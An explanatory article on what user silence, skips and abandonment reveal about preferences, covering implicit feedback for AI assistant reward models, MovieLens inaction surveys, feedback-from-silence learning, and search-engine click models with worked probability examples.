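# Inferring what users want from what they ignore in AI assistants

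## What does it mean to ignore an AI assistant?

Implicit feedback is user behaviour that a computer system records in passing, such as copying text, retrying a request or leaving, rather than a rating the system asks for. Companies that run AI assistants (chatbots, and tools that suggest code to programmers) collect it in large amounts, and some train their models on it. But users don't visibly respond to most of what an assistant displays. For example, someone might ask a chatbot how to word a complaint to a landlord, read the answer, copy nothing and close the window. The log would be the same whether they learned what they needed or found the advice useless and telephoned a friend.

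Non-engagement, the broadest term, is the absence of any recorded response to something the assistant displayed. An uncopied answer counts as non-engagement even if the conversation continues for another hour. A skip is more specific: the user passes over one displayed item and goes on to another, as programmers often do with code completions, the snippets a coding tool suggests as they type. Abandonment means ending a query or conversation without a recorded action on its results. The person with the landlord abandoned the chat in this sense, but if they left because they already had what they came for, search researchers would call it good abandonment.

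Ignoring something also differs from refusing it. According to GitHub's documentation for its coding assistant Copilot, a programmer can accept a suggestion, dismiss it, or ignore it by continuing to type. Unlike a dismissal, which the system can log as an act, continuing to type leaves no explicit response. Product terminology blurs this difference. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, describes suggestions in its coding assistant Amazon Q as "abandoned" when the user kept typing or did something else without explicitly accepting or rejecting them, but the metric that counts these cases has "dismissal" in its name. By the definitions above, these cases are non-engagement, usually skips, rather than dismissals.

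People often ignore suggestions even from a tool they like well enough to use. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 programming students a completion tool that logged what happened to each suggestion. On average, each student ignored 36.3 suggestions, by typing something else, clicking elsewhere or running their code, and accepted 18.4 without changing them.

### Why developers want implicit feedback

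Developers commonly shape an assistant's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first judge a sample of outputs, and the developers use those judgements to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and gives a numerical estimate of how much people would like the answer. The assistant then produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the model it started as. No person looks at most of the new answers, so the reward model's errors about people's preferences pass into the assistant.

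Paid annotators have traditionally supplied the judgements. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, object that annotators follow guidelines and may not share users' priorities. Asking users directly yields little feedback. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding chat inside Google. The developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, which Nam, Salawa and Chandra attribute to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also use chat logs because requests for direct feedback can disrupt the user. Copying, retrying and leaving require no such request because users do them anyway.

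Answers that drew no response are hard to handle because the simplest kind of reward model needs a label for every example. Han and colleagues trained theirs on the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. They labelled a message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it had none, although only about 0.1% of messages receive one. These labels are fine for predicting hearts, but when the predicted chance of a heart serves as a reward, a 0 counts against the answer. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) makes the negative interpretation explicit, stating that bypassing a suggestion "implies contextual irrelevance or dissatisfaction".

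### What a recorded response requires

That inference leaves out two other explanations. For a system to record a favourable response such as a copy, the user must examine the item (actually look at it), must want it, and must express this in a way that the system logs. As a formula:

P(recorded response) = P(examined) × P(wanted, if examined) × P(expressed and logged, if examined and wanted)

A programmer may not accept a code completion because they are in the middle of a word and never look at it, because they read it and find it wrong, or because they like it but type it out by hand. Hutchison and colleagues call this last behaviour a "slow accept", and 34 of their 55 students did it at least once, though the average was only 1.3 times per student. A tool that logs only Tab presses would count each slow accept as a suggestion the student did not accept, even though the student wanted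 it exactly as written.

In chat the last step probably fails far more often, because most uses of an answer leave no trace. A user who asks for the capital of France has nothing more to do after reading the reply. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who copy good answers to factual questions into their notes but rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, however much they enjoyed it. Its model has two factors, whether the user liked the answer and whether the user acted, while the formula above has three. A copy appears in the log only when the user both liked the answer and acted. The other three combinations look the same in the log, so this is a problem in positive-unlabelled learning, the study of data in which some positives are marked and the rest is a mixture of positives and negatives.

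Two answers can be ignored equally often even when readers are much more likely to want one than the other. Suppose half of users examine the first answer, 80% of those want it, and half of those who want it copy it. The copy rate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%. Now suppose everyone examines the second answer, only 20% want it, and all of those copy it. The copy rate is again 20%, so 80% of users are silent in both cases, but the share of readers who want the answer is four times as large for the first as for the second.

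### How much silence shows

Even if every user reads every answer, silence can be weak evidence of dissatisfaction. Suppose 70 of 100 answers satisfy the user, 20% of satisfied users copy the answer, and dissatisfied users never do. Users would copy 14 answers and leave 86 uncopied, of which 56 were satisfactory and 30 were not. Silence therefore raises the chance that a user is dissatisfied only from 30% to about 35%. A developer who labelled all 86 silent answers as failures would be wrong about 56 of them, nearly two in three.

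If half of the 30 dissatisfied users instead do something visible, such as pressing a retry button, the silent group shrinks by 15 to 71, and the chance that a silent user is dissatisfied falls to 15 out of 71, or about 21%. Silence is now weak evidence of satisfaction, but only because some unhappy users do something that the system records. The answers and the users' opinions of them haven't changed.

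Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general form:

odds of dissatisfaction after silence = odds before × P(silent, if dissatisfied) ÷ P(silent, if satisfied)

In the first case the final ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, so the odds of dissatisfaction rise. In the second it is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63, so the odds fall. If exactly a fifth of dissatisfied users retried, the ratio would be 1 and silence would carry no information. Silence is informative only to the extent that satisfied and dissatisfied users stay silent at different rates. Those rates depend on which buttons a product offers and which actions it logs, so a change of interface can reverse whether silence suggests satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

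The effect is even smaller when users rarely react. If hearts go to one message in a thousand, then even if every heart marks a satisfied user, the absence of a heart raises the chance of dissatisfaction from 30% to only about 30.03%. That is an average over all answers, and a model trained on a million examples can still learn which kinds of answer attract hearts, but a missing heart reveals almost nothing about any one answer. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3. Users gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to fewer than 5% of its messages, in roughly equal numbers. Independent crowdworkers who rated a sample judged 83.1% of the bot's messages good overall, and 82.5% of those that had drawn no reaction. The reactions themselves were informative, since the crowdworkers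 approved of 89.7% of the liked messages and only 38.4% of those that users had marked as off topic. The crowdworkers may not have wanted what the users wanted, but a 0.6-point gap between messages with no reaction and messages overall gives a training method little to learn from.

The 70% in the worked example is close to what users report. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, paid 1,058 people to chat with AI models about tasks they chose and to note privately what they thought of the replies. Of these reactions, 72.2% were plain approval. The assumption that half of dissatisfied users reveal themselves is harder to check. The researchers found 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction in the private notes, but only 450 when they had a language model look for signs of displeasure in the users' next messages. So a system that interprets messages might catch roughly half. A system that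 only counts retries would catch much less, because just 2.9% of the users' messages repeated or revised the earlier request. People mostly kept building on a reply, whatever they privately thought of it. If only a tenth of the dissatisfied users in the example retried, the chance that a silent user was dissatisfied would be about 33%, above the 30% for all users. Whether silence suggests satisfaction or dissatisfaction may therefore depend on whether the developer interprets messages or only counts retries. These proportions are a rough guide to ordinary use, because the participants knew that the researchers wanted their opinions, which may have sharpened them.

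Interface features unrelated to an answer's wording, such as response time, also affect how many people respond. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and may vote for the better reply. Visitors asked a second question in 22% of conversations and reacted to a message in 13%. Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, but slower answers did not do detectably worse in the votes. A vote compares two answers, so it cannot capture the effect of a delay that slows both. A developer who treated early departures as judgements of the text would have marked answers down because of server congestion.

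The way an answer is delivered can also change users' opinions of it. The website sometimes displayed a stored answer all at once instead of streaming it as the model wrote it. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when streamed but 29% when displayed all at once, when it also received fewer thumbs-up and more thumbs-down. The presentation changed what users thought of the answer and may also have changed how readily they gave feedback, and a log of responses combines the two effects.

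What counts as leaving early also differs between products. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) compares several assistants in a collection of conversations called ShareChat. The median conversation had one exchange on Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, and three on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Leaving after one answer is therefore normal on Perplexity but somewhat abrupt on the others. A developer who treated every one-question conversation as a failure would misjudge many ordinary Perplexity conversations, since at least half of those in the collection ended after one exchange.

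## Why do people pass over what they are shown?

Logs record that a user did nothing, so researchers who want to know why have to ask. Zhao, Willemsen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting user inaction in recommender systems*, did so on MovieLens, a free website that recommends films. They surveyed users of the live site about films that it had displayed and that the users had not acted on, drawing on psychological theories of decision making to interpret the answers. IntoTheMinds' *Recommendation systems*, a market-research firm's summary of the paper, gives the share of each reason:

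| Reason | What it means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | The user did not see the film on the page | 38.6% |
| Not now | The film did not suit the occasion | 18.2% |
| Already watched | The user had seen the film before | 14.6% |
| Others better | The user preferred another film | 9.5% |
| Explore later | The user wanted to find out more before deciding | 6.9% |
| Would not enjoy | The film did not match the user's taste | 5.8% |
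| Already decided to watch | The user had already chosen to see the film | 5.8% |

Users were as likely to ignore a film because they already planned to watch it as because they expected to dislike it. Even among the ignored films they had noticed, expected dislike was the reason for fewer than one in ten. If "others better" also counts as an unfavourable judgement, the two reasons make up about 15% of the answers.

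These are people's own accounts, and someone who glanced at a poster and forgot it might honestly report not having noticed it. Eye-tracking is a more direct check. The figure for dislike is probably low partly because the recommender tries to display films that suit the user. *OtherTube* (2022) describes a tool that showed people strangers' YouTube recommendations, which were not tailored to them. Of its 41 users, 25 said they had not watched some videos because the content did not relate to their interests. That is a share of people and the MovieLens figures are shares of reasons, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, ignoring an item is probably stronger evidence of dislike when the item was not chosen to suit the user.

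Many people also keep their dislikes to themselves. Most users interviewed for *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) said they "do nothing" about recommendations they don't want, though others pressed buttons such as YouTube's "not interested". One user knew how to turn unwanted recommendations off but reported being too lazy to do it. Some users who stay silent would therefore have said no if it took no effort.

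The reason a user passes over an item affects what the system should do next. The *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), looking back on the MovieLens survey, notes that some reasons count against recommending a film again, while others make it very beneficial to show the film in the next round. For example, the system should show a film again if the user overlooked it, but not if they expect to hate it. Other behaviour gives some clues about which reason applies. IntoTheMinds reports that users who were likely to rate a film were also more likely to have watched it already and less likely to want to explore it later. In tests on past data, Zhao, Willemsen and colleagues found that a model of these reasons could help predict users' actions and time recommendations.

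### Ignored films as training data

A year later, the same researchers examined how well recommenders learn from ignored films. *From Preference into Decision Making* (Zhao, Willemsen and colleagues, 2019) used a year of MovieLens logs covering 22,000 users, 45 million film displays and 1.16 million positive actions, or about one action for every 39 displays. A positive action meant rating a film at least four stars out of five, clicking to see its details or adding it to a wishlist. The researchers trained models on the logs up to the end of October 2017, then tested how well the models predicted which films each user would act on over the next two and a half months.

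The main measure was mean average precision, or MAP. Each model ranks films for a user. For each film the user later acted on, one calculates the fraction of films at or above its place in the ranking that the user later acted on. The user's score is the average of these fractions, and MAP is the mean score over all users. Suppose a user later acted on two films. If the model ranked them first and fourth, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the score is 0.75. If it ranked them fifth and eighth, the fractions are 1/5 and 2/8, and the score is 0.225. MAP@8 counts only the top eight places.

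Several of the models differed only in how they learned from films without a positive action. Each represented every user and every film by 32 numbers, and combined these into a score f for how well the film suited the user. The simplest, the logistic model, turns each score into a probability of action:

P(action) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

Training pushes this probability towards 1 for films the user acted on and towards 0 for the negatives, the films that serve as examples of what the user did not want. A second kind, the softmax model, treats the films as competitors for the user's choice. The pairwise model looks at two films at a time and uses only the difference between their scores:

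P(a preferred to b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(f_a − f_b)))

Zhao and colleagues trained each kind twice, once with displayed but ignored films as the negatives and once with films drawn at random from the catalogue. The MAP@8 scores were:

| Model | Ignored films as negatives | Random films as negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.0006 | 0.104 |
| Softmax | 0.0006 | 0.097 |
| Pairwise | 0.114 | 0.106 |

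With ignored films as negative examples, about one in 74 of the logistic model's top-eight lists contained a correct film. Using the same data, the pairwise model averaged about one correct film per list.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that logistic and softmax models are very sensitive to the choice of negatives. This may be because training on displayed films does little to lower the scores of films that the site rarely displays. Users act on so few of the films they see that a logistic model can fit the data fairly well by giving almost every displayed film a low score, equivalent to about a 2.6% chance of action. But MovieLens has some 60,000 films, and the average user had only about 2,000 displays in the whole year. A rarely displayed film's score may therefore stay near its starting point of zero, equivalent to a 50% chance. When the model then ranks the whole catalogue, obscure films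 can come out above the ones that the site had picked for the user. Random negatives prevent this because they lower scores throughout the catalogue.

Another of their results fits this explanation. The researchers used a stronger model to choose 24 candidate films for each user and the logistic model to rank them. Users later acted on 12.3% of the 24 films but on 8.9% of the logistic model's top eight, so a random order would have done better on average.

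In the pairwise model, each comparison raises the chosen film's score by as much as it lowers the ignored film's. Only the differences between scores matter, so the general rarity of action cannot lower the scores of displayed films as a group. The softmax model also compares films, but the version trained on ignored films was also trained on pages where the user chose nothing. At 24 films to a page, more than a third of pages must have drawn no positive action. Each of those pages trains the model to score doing nothing above all 24 films, which is close to an absolute judgement of them.

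A pairwise comparison also assumes less about what the user wants than an absolute label does. In their slides, Zhao and colleagues give the example of someone who opens YouTube, is interested in two videos and watches one. An absolute label would count the other video as unwanted, while a pairwise label records only that the user preferred the one they watched, so the other can still rank above thousands of videos. But even the pairwise label is unjustified if the user never noticed the second video, and "not noticed" was the most common reason in the MovieLens survey. If users mostly overlook films at the bottom of the page, a pairwise model will learn to rank films from the top higher.

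Ignored films did help the best models. A model that read each user's past actions in sequence, with random films as negatives, scored 0.119. Reordering its candidates with the pairwise model trained on ignored films raised the score to 0.140, but using the logistic model instead lowered it to 0.040. The highest score, 0.141, came from a model that took in whole pages, with each film marked for whether the user had acted on it. This model learned from the data what being ignored implied for the user's next choices, rather than assuming that ignored films were bad. All these scores measure how well a model predicts later actions on the site, including clicks, and a user can click on a film and then not enjoy it.

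### Continuing with something unwanted

People also engage with things they don't want, which makes the positive examples less reliable. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two states between interest and disinterest. In hesitation, the user is unsure and spends extra effort before deciding. In tolerance, the user starts something out of curiosity and carries on despite realising that they are not interested, for example by half-watching a video at double speed.

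Two surveys run through CSDN, a large Chinese website for software developers, received 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. In the first, 94% said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second, 59% said they felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time when they spent a while on something and then found it uninteresting, and 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform where this kept happening. The respondents were more technical than the general public, and yes-or-no questions about whether people would leave probably exaggerate how many would.

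The same action can also mean different things. In the surveys, ninety per cent agreed that clicking on a product without buying or saving it implies that the user is not truly interested. In the MovieLens study, a click to see a film's details counted as a positive action whatever the user did next. Neither rule can always be right, because a user who looks at the details and leaves may have been put off or may be planning to come back.

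There is also behavioural evidence. In logs from the shopping site Taobao and the short-video app Kuaishou, Zou and colleagues found that users who showed more signs of tolerance were less active. They then ran an experiment on a video platform with millions of users, where the recommender stopped treating these signs as ordinary interest. The number of users who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67%. The increase is small, but it is better evidence than the survey answers because it compares what people did under the two systems. It does not show that users enjoyed the videos more, since people also return out of habit.

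### Silence from people who are teaching

People sometimes stay silent deliberately. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) studied people teaching a computer program. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) extended the work in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. Volunteers trained an animated dog to run towards rats, which appeared at 12 points around the edge of a field. After each move, a trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

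Many dog trainers give a treat for the right behaviour and nothing for the wrong one, so the dog can learn from a missing treat that it made a mistake. Loftin and colleagues found this pattern in 125 of 227 sessions in which people trained a virtual dog. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both right and wrong moves. Only 6 sessions showed the reverse, with punishment for wrong moves and silence after right ones, and in 3 the trainer rarely responded at all. The researchers had recruited partly from dog-training groups, which probably made the treat-only pattern more common. Among workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, about 86% of sessions had responses to both kinds of move and 11% had mainly rewards. Drawing the dog as a robot made no significant difference.

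A simple way to program the learner is to count a reward as +1, a punishment as −1 and silence as 0. Loftin, Peng and colleagues, in *Learning Something from Nothing*, point out that a zero is ambiguous. It is better than −1, which suggests keeping the behaviour, and worse than +1, which suggests trying something else. Their alternative is to model how each trainer decides whether to respond. Let μ₊ be the chance that a trainer does nothing after a move they think is right, μ₋ the chance that they do nothing after a move they think is wrong, and ε the chance that they misjudge the move. Then:

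P(silent, if the move was right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silent, if the move was wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A trainer who mainly rewards, with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, has a 14% chance of staying silent after a right move and an 86% chance after a wrong one. Using these two rates in Bayes' rule makes silence evidence of a mistake, since it is about six times as likely after a wrong move. For a trainer who mainly punishes, the two rates swap, and silence is equally strong evidence that the dog was right.

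The learner doesn't know at first which kind of trainer it has. The researchers' algorithm works this out from cases where rewards and punishments have already made the right move clear, by checking how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong moves. For each rat position, it then scores every possible move by a formula of this form:

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × (silences)

The weight β is positive if this trainer tends to be silent after right moves, negative if they tend to be silent after wrong ones, and close to zero if silence is equally likely after either. With human trainers, the dog learned the whole task in 50% of sessions when it used this algorithm and in 23% when it used a version that ignored silence. Only 26 people in the study completed any training, and most of them had trained dogs before.

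The researchers used simulated trainers to test how a wrong assumption about silence affects learning. Each algorithm had to work out which of 192 behaviours the trainer had in mind, and the trainer mainly gave rewards. An algorithm with the correct assumption took 65 steps on average, one that inferred the trainer's habits took 69, and one that ignored silence took 153. An algorithm that took silence as approval failed to learn the behaviour in most runs. If a developer cannot tell whether silence means approval or disapproval, discarding it is therefore much safer than guessing.

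Habits can also change during training. In the first group, volunteers switched from one pattern to another in 15% of sessions, most often from mainly giving rewards to responding to both kinds of move. One participant rewarded every correct move at first and only occasional ones once the dog had improved. Silence after a correct move therefore meant something different by the end of the session, and the algorithm could not represent the change.

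### Which reasons apply to assistants?

A user who reads a film's title in a list still has to watch the film to benefit from it, but a user who reads a chatbot's answer may already have its full benefit. Code completions fall in between, because reading one can remind a programmer what to type, but the code still has to get into the file. The MovieLens reasons therefore apply better to completions than to chat, but the percentages don't apply to either.

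The explanations "not noticed" and "not now" apply most clearly to unrequested suggestions, such as code completions. People who ask a chatbot a question have chosen when to ask it and usually look at the reply, but they may skip most of a long one or overlook the follow-up questions that some products show beneath it.

"Others better" applies when an assistant shows several completions or drafts. When it shows only one answer, the better alternative is likely to be outside the log, such as a search result or a colleague's advice. The developer then has no second item for a pairwise comparison, the method that handled ignored films. "Explore later" is plausible for a long plan or reading list that the user means to come back to.

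"Already watched" applies mostly to films and other things that people tend to consume once. With assistants, the nearest equivalent is an answer that tells users what they already know, which could be a fault in the answer or a welcome confirmation. "Already decided to watch" is rare in the film survey, but its equivalent, where the user accepts the advice and acts on it somewhere else, may be common with assistants.

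The 5.8% for "would not enjoy" is probably too low for assistants. A recommender picks from films that have already found an audience, while an assistant writes something new each time, and what it writes can be wrong. The survey of MovieLens users can't show how much higher the figure should be.

Something similar to tolerance probably occurs in chat. A user who sends five more messages may be enjoying the conversation or trying to repair a bad first answer, so a long conversation is no more reliable a sign of success than a half-watched video.

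The dog trainers are the least like ordinary users, because they knew they were teaching and responded to most moves. By that study's standards, nearly all users of assistants, including the developers in Google's coding chat, would belong in the group that rarely responds. An algorithm could hardly estimate one person's habits from so little feedback, so it would have to pool many users. A pooled estimate cannot separate people who praise good answers and ignore bad ones from people who complain about bad answers and ignore good ones.

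## How can one tell whether the user looked?

An ignored item is evidence about quality only if the user looked at it, and ordinary logs do not record where people look. Search researchers have approached this problem by recording eye movements and by building click models, which are probabilistic models of how users look through a list and decide what to click.

### Where searchers look

Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of students at Cornell University while they searched with Google. They reported the experiments in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005) and analysed them in more detail in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007). A first group of 34 students each answered ten questions, and 29 of them gave usable recordings. Five questions asked for a particular web page, such as the route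 map for Greyhound buses, and five asked for a fact, such as where New York's tallest mountain is. The students chose their own search terms.

A second group of 22 students answered the same questions, but a server between their browsers and Google changed the order of the results for some of them. Of the 16 with usable recordings, six saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page of results in reverse order. None of the students suspected any manipulation.

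The researchers counted a result as viewed if the student's gaze rested at least once on the text describing it. Such a pause of the eyes, or fixation, lasts about 200 to 300 milliseconds. Students viewed the first two results about equally often and the later ones less. Attention dropped after the sixth result, because only the first five or six fitted on the screen, but students who scrolled down spread their attention more evenly over the rest. They generally looked from top to bottom and did not look far past a result before clicking it. The table gives the percentage of times that students in the first group had viewed each result before they clicked the first, third or fifth:

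| Result viewed | Before clicking 1 | Before clicking 3 | Before clicking 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.6% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 82.6% | 63.6% |
| 3 | 30.2% | 95.7% | 81.8% |
| 4 | 17.3% | 47.8% | 63.6% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 21.7% | 100% |
| 6 | 4.3% | 8.7% | 18.2% |

People presumably see a result before they click it, so a figure such as 90.6% for the first result gives an idea of how much the eye-tracker missed. The percentages in the last column are all multiples of one eleventh, so they are probably based on only 11 clicks.

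To compare clicks with quality, the researchers asked separate judges to rank the results by how promising their descriptions looked. The students' clicks followed position more closely than they followed these rankings. Among searches in the second group's normal and swapped orders where a student clicked just one of the top two results, students clicked the first result in 34 of the 36 cases where the judges preferred it. When the judges preferred the second result, students clicked it in only 9 of 24 cases.

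This is position bias, the tendency of items in prominent places to get more responses whatever their quality. Students viewed the top two results about equally often, so a failure to see the second one cannot fully explain the bias here. Joachims and colleagues suspect that students trusted Google to put the best result first, an effect known as trust bias. So even a perfect record of what a user looked at would not show exactly what a skip means.

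The quality of the results still affected what students clicked. With the reversed order, the average position of a clicked result moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per search fell from 0.80 to 0.64. The results students clicked were also worse, with an average rank from the judges of 2.45, compared with 2.10 in the normal order. A user might therefore ignore a result in a good list that they would have clicked in a poor one.

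### Turning skips into preferences

Because a click depends so much on the surrounding list, Joachims and colleagues tested rules that compare results instead of labelling each as good or bad. Their main rule, often called "skip above", treats a clicked result as preferable to every unclicked result higher on the page. If a user clicks results 1, 3 and 5 of ten, the rule yields three preferences: 3 over 2, 5 over 2, and 5 over 4. The click on result 1 yields none because nothing is above it, and results 6 to 10 do not appear in any pair.

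A user who clicks result 5 but not result 4 or 6 is much more likely to have looked at result 4 than result 6, since people usually work down the page. In the eye-tracking data, students had looked at the fourth result before 64% of their clicks on the fifth, and at the sixth before only 18%. An item below the last click is therefore more like one the system never displayed than one the user rejected.

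The researchers then checked how often each rule's preferences agreed with the judges'. They could expect at most about 90% agreement, because two judges who both had a preference agreed 89.5% of the time. The table applies five rules to the example, assuming the user clicked in the order 1, 3, 5. The normal-order figures come from the first group of students and the reversed-order figures from the second.

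| Rule | Preferences in the example | Agreement, normal order | Agreement, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click over all skips above | 3 over 2, 5 over 2, 5 over 4 | 80.8% | 83.0% |
| Last click over all skips above | 5 over 2, 5 over 4 | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Click over a skip just above | 3 over 2, 5 over 4 | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| Click over an unclicked result just below | 1 over 2, 3 over 4, 5 over 6 | 84.1% | 70.0% |
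| Later click over earlier click | 3 over 1, 5 over 1, 5 over 3 | 67.2% | 28.6% |

The three rules based on skips above a click worked about equally well in both orders. The rule that uses the next result down looks best in the normal order, but much of its success comes from Google's ranking, since a user who always blindly clicked the first result would produce preferences that matched the judges' 62.4% of the time. The rule about later clicks was unreliable, although its reversed-order figure has a margin of error of more than 27 points.

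A user who skips a result is judging its description, because they have not opened the page. The skip-above rule agreed with judges' assessments of the descriptions 83.1% of the time and with their assessments of the pages 78.2% of the time, for the same group of students.

Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, point out the more serious problem that skip-above preferences always contradict the current order. Suppose result A appears above result B in 1,000 searches, and 700 users click only A while 100 click only B. The rule yields 100 preferences for B over A and none for A over B. A search engine that learned from these preferences alone would move B to the top, even though seven times as many people chose A. Such mistakes can occur even when average agreement is about 80%, especially on popular searches where the top result is nearly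 always right.

The skip-above rule also yields nothing when the user clicks nothing, as happened in about 40% of the second group's searches. To use some of these searches, Joachims and colleagues assumed that a student who clicked nothing, reworded the search and then clicked a result had viewed and rejected the top two results of the first search. The resulting preferences for the clicked result over those two agreed with the judges 84.2% of the time, about as often as skip-above preferences did. The researchers knew which searches belonged to the same question, whereas a search engine would have to guess.

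### Three models of how people read a list

Click models also use the results that these rules leave out, by estimating the chance that the user examined each one. They give each result an attractiveness, a, the chance that someone who examines the result clicks it. The models differ in how they estimate examination.

In the position-based model, the chance of examination, e, depends only on the result's place in the list:

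P(click) = e × a

A user may not click a result because it was unattractive or because they never looked at it, and the model assigns a probability to each explanation. To estimate the chance that the user examined a result (e) separately from the chance that they found it attractive once they had (a), a developer needs logs in which the same results appeared in different positions. Otherwise the click rate gives only the product, e × a.

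Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, proposed the cascade model. It assumes that users start at the top, consider each result in turn, click the first attractive one and stop. To click the third result, for example, a user must find the first two unattractive:

P(click on the third) = (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × a₃

Under this model, the user examined and rejected everything above the click and examined nothing below it. If there was no click, the user rejected the whole list.

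The dynamic Bayesian network model of Chapelle and Zhang also has users work down from the top, but they may continue after a click. It separates attractiveness from satisfaction, s, the chance that the page satisfies a user who has clicked on it. A further number, γ, is the chance that a user who is not yet satisfied carries on:

P(examines the next result, after examining one without clicking) = γ

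P(examines the next result, after a click) = γ × (1 − s)

In this model, the user examined every unclicked result above the last click and found it unattractive. After the last click, the user may have stopped because the page satisfied them, given up, or looked further and found nothing attractive. A result's overall relevance is a × s, so a result with a tempting title and a useless page scores poorly.

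A small example shows how much the three models can differ. Suppose a page has three results, each with an attractiveness of 0.4, and the user clicks only the second. For the position-based model, suppose the user examines the results with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. For the dynamic Bayesian network, let γ be 0.9 and suppose the second result satisfies half of the people who click it.

In the position-based model, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an unclicked result would have attracted this user, a formula that Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) set out in *CLAX*, their paper on a software library for click models:

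P(attractive, if not clicked) = (1 − e) × a ÷ (1 − e × a)

For the third result this is 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 25%. Similar calculations give the other figures:

| Model | First result examined | First result attractive | Third result examined | Third result attractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based | 84% | 6% | 38% | 25% |
| Cascade | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Dynamic Bayesian network | 100% | 0% | 33% | 27% |

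In all three models, the skipped first result is probably or certainly unattractive to this user. The third result's chance of being attractive stays at 40% in the cascade model, in which the user never saw it, but falls to about 25% in the other two.

The dynamic Bayesian network's estimate also depends on the page the user clicked. If that page satisfied 90% of its visitors instead of half, the chance that the user examined the third result would fall from 33% to 6%. The chance that the third result is attractive would be 38%, almost the same as before the user failed to click it. The lack of further clicks also makes it more likely that the clicked page satisfied the user, raising that chance from 50% to 61% in the original example.

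### Which model fits best?

Craswell and colleagues compared explanations of position bias by changing the order of results on a major search engine and observing how clicks changed. The cascade model best explained the clicks near the top of the page. Simple position models, including one in which attention fades steadily down the page, fitted poorly.

Chapelle and Zhang tested the models on 58 million search sessions from the UK. For each page that had appeared both in first place and lower down, they set aside the sessions in which it came first and used the rest to predict how often users would click it in first place. The dynamic Bayesian network was the most accurate. The cascade model beat the position-based model, but they could test the cascade model only on sessions with exactly one click.

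One search shows why a result's position alone is not enough to tell whether the user looked at it. When people in the UK searched for "myspace", 97% clicked www.myspace.com if it came first, but only 11% if it came second, typically below the site's UK version, uk.myspace.com. From the sessions in which it was not first, a variant of the position-based model predicted that 21% would click it in first place, because moving down one place roughly halves the click rate on average. The dynamic Bayesian network predicted 95%, because in that model the excellent result above could explain the missing clicks.

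A later comparison was less favourable. *A Comparative Study of Click Models for Web Search* (Grotov, Chuklin and colleagues, 2015) used 32 million sessions from the Russian search engine Yandex and found that no model was best on every measure. In predicting clicks on the first result, the cascade model had a typical error of 0.24, the dynamic Bayesian network 0.29 and the position-based model 0.35. But the position-based model was better at separating pages that people had judged relevant from those they had judged irrelevant. It scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the other two scored about 0.52. The cascade model also gives zero probability to any session with a second click, so it rules out the user who clicked results 1, 3 and 5.

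The lowest error in predicting clicks, 0.21, came from a simplified dynamic Bayesian network in which users always continue down the list until they are satisfied. Under this assumption, users examine nothing below their last click. For the user who clicked 1, 3 and 5, the model counts results 2 and 4 as rejected and leaves out 6 to 10, as the skip-above rule does. Unlike that rule, it also counts clicks in a result's favour, so result A in the earlier example would keep its place above B.

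A model can predict clicks well without identifying what users want. Using logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, Hager and colleagues found that the models that predicted clicks best were not always the best at ranking pages, although cascade-type models ranked well.

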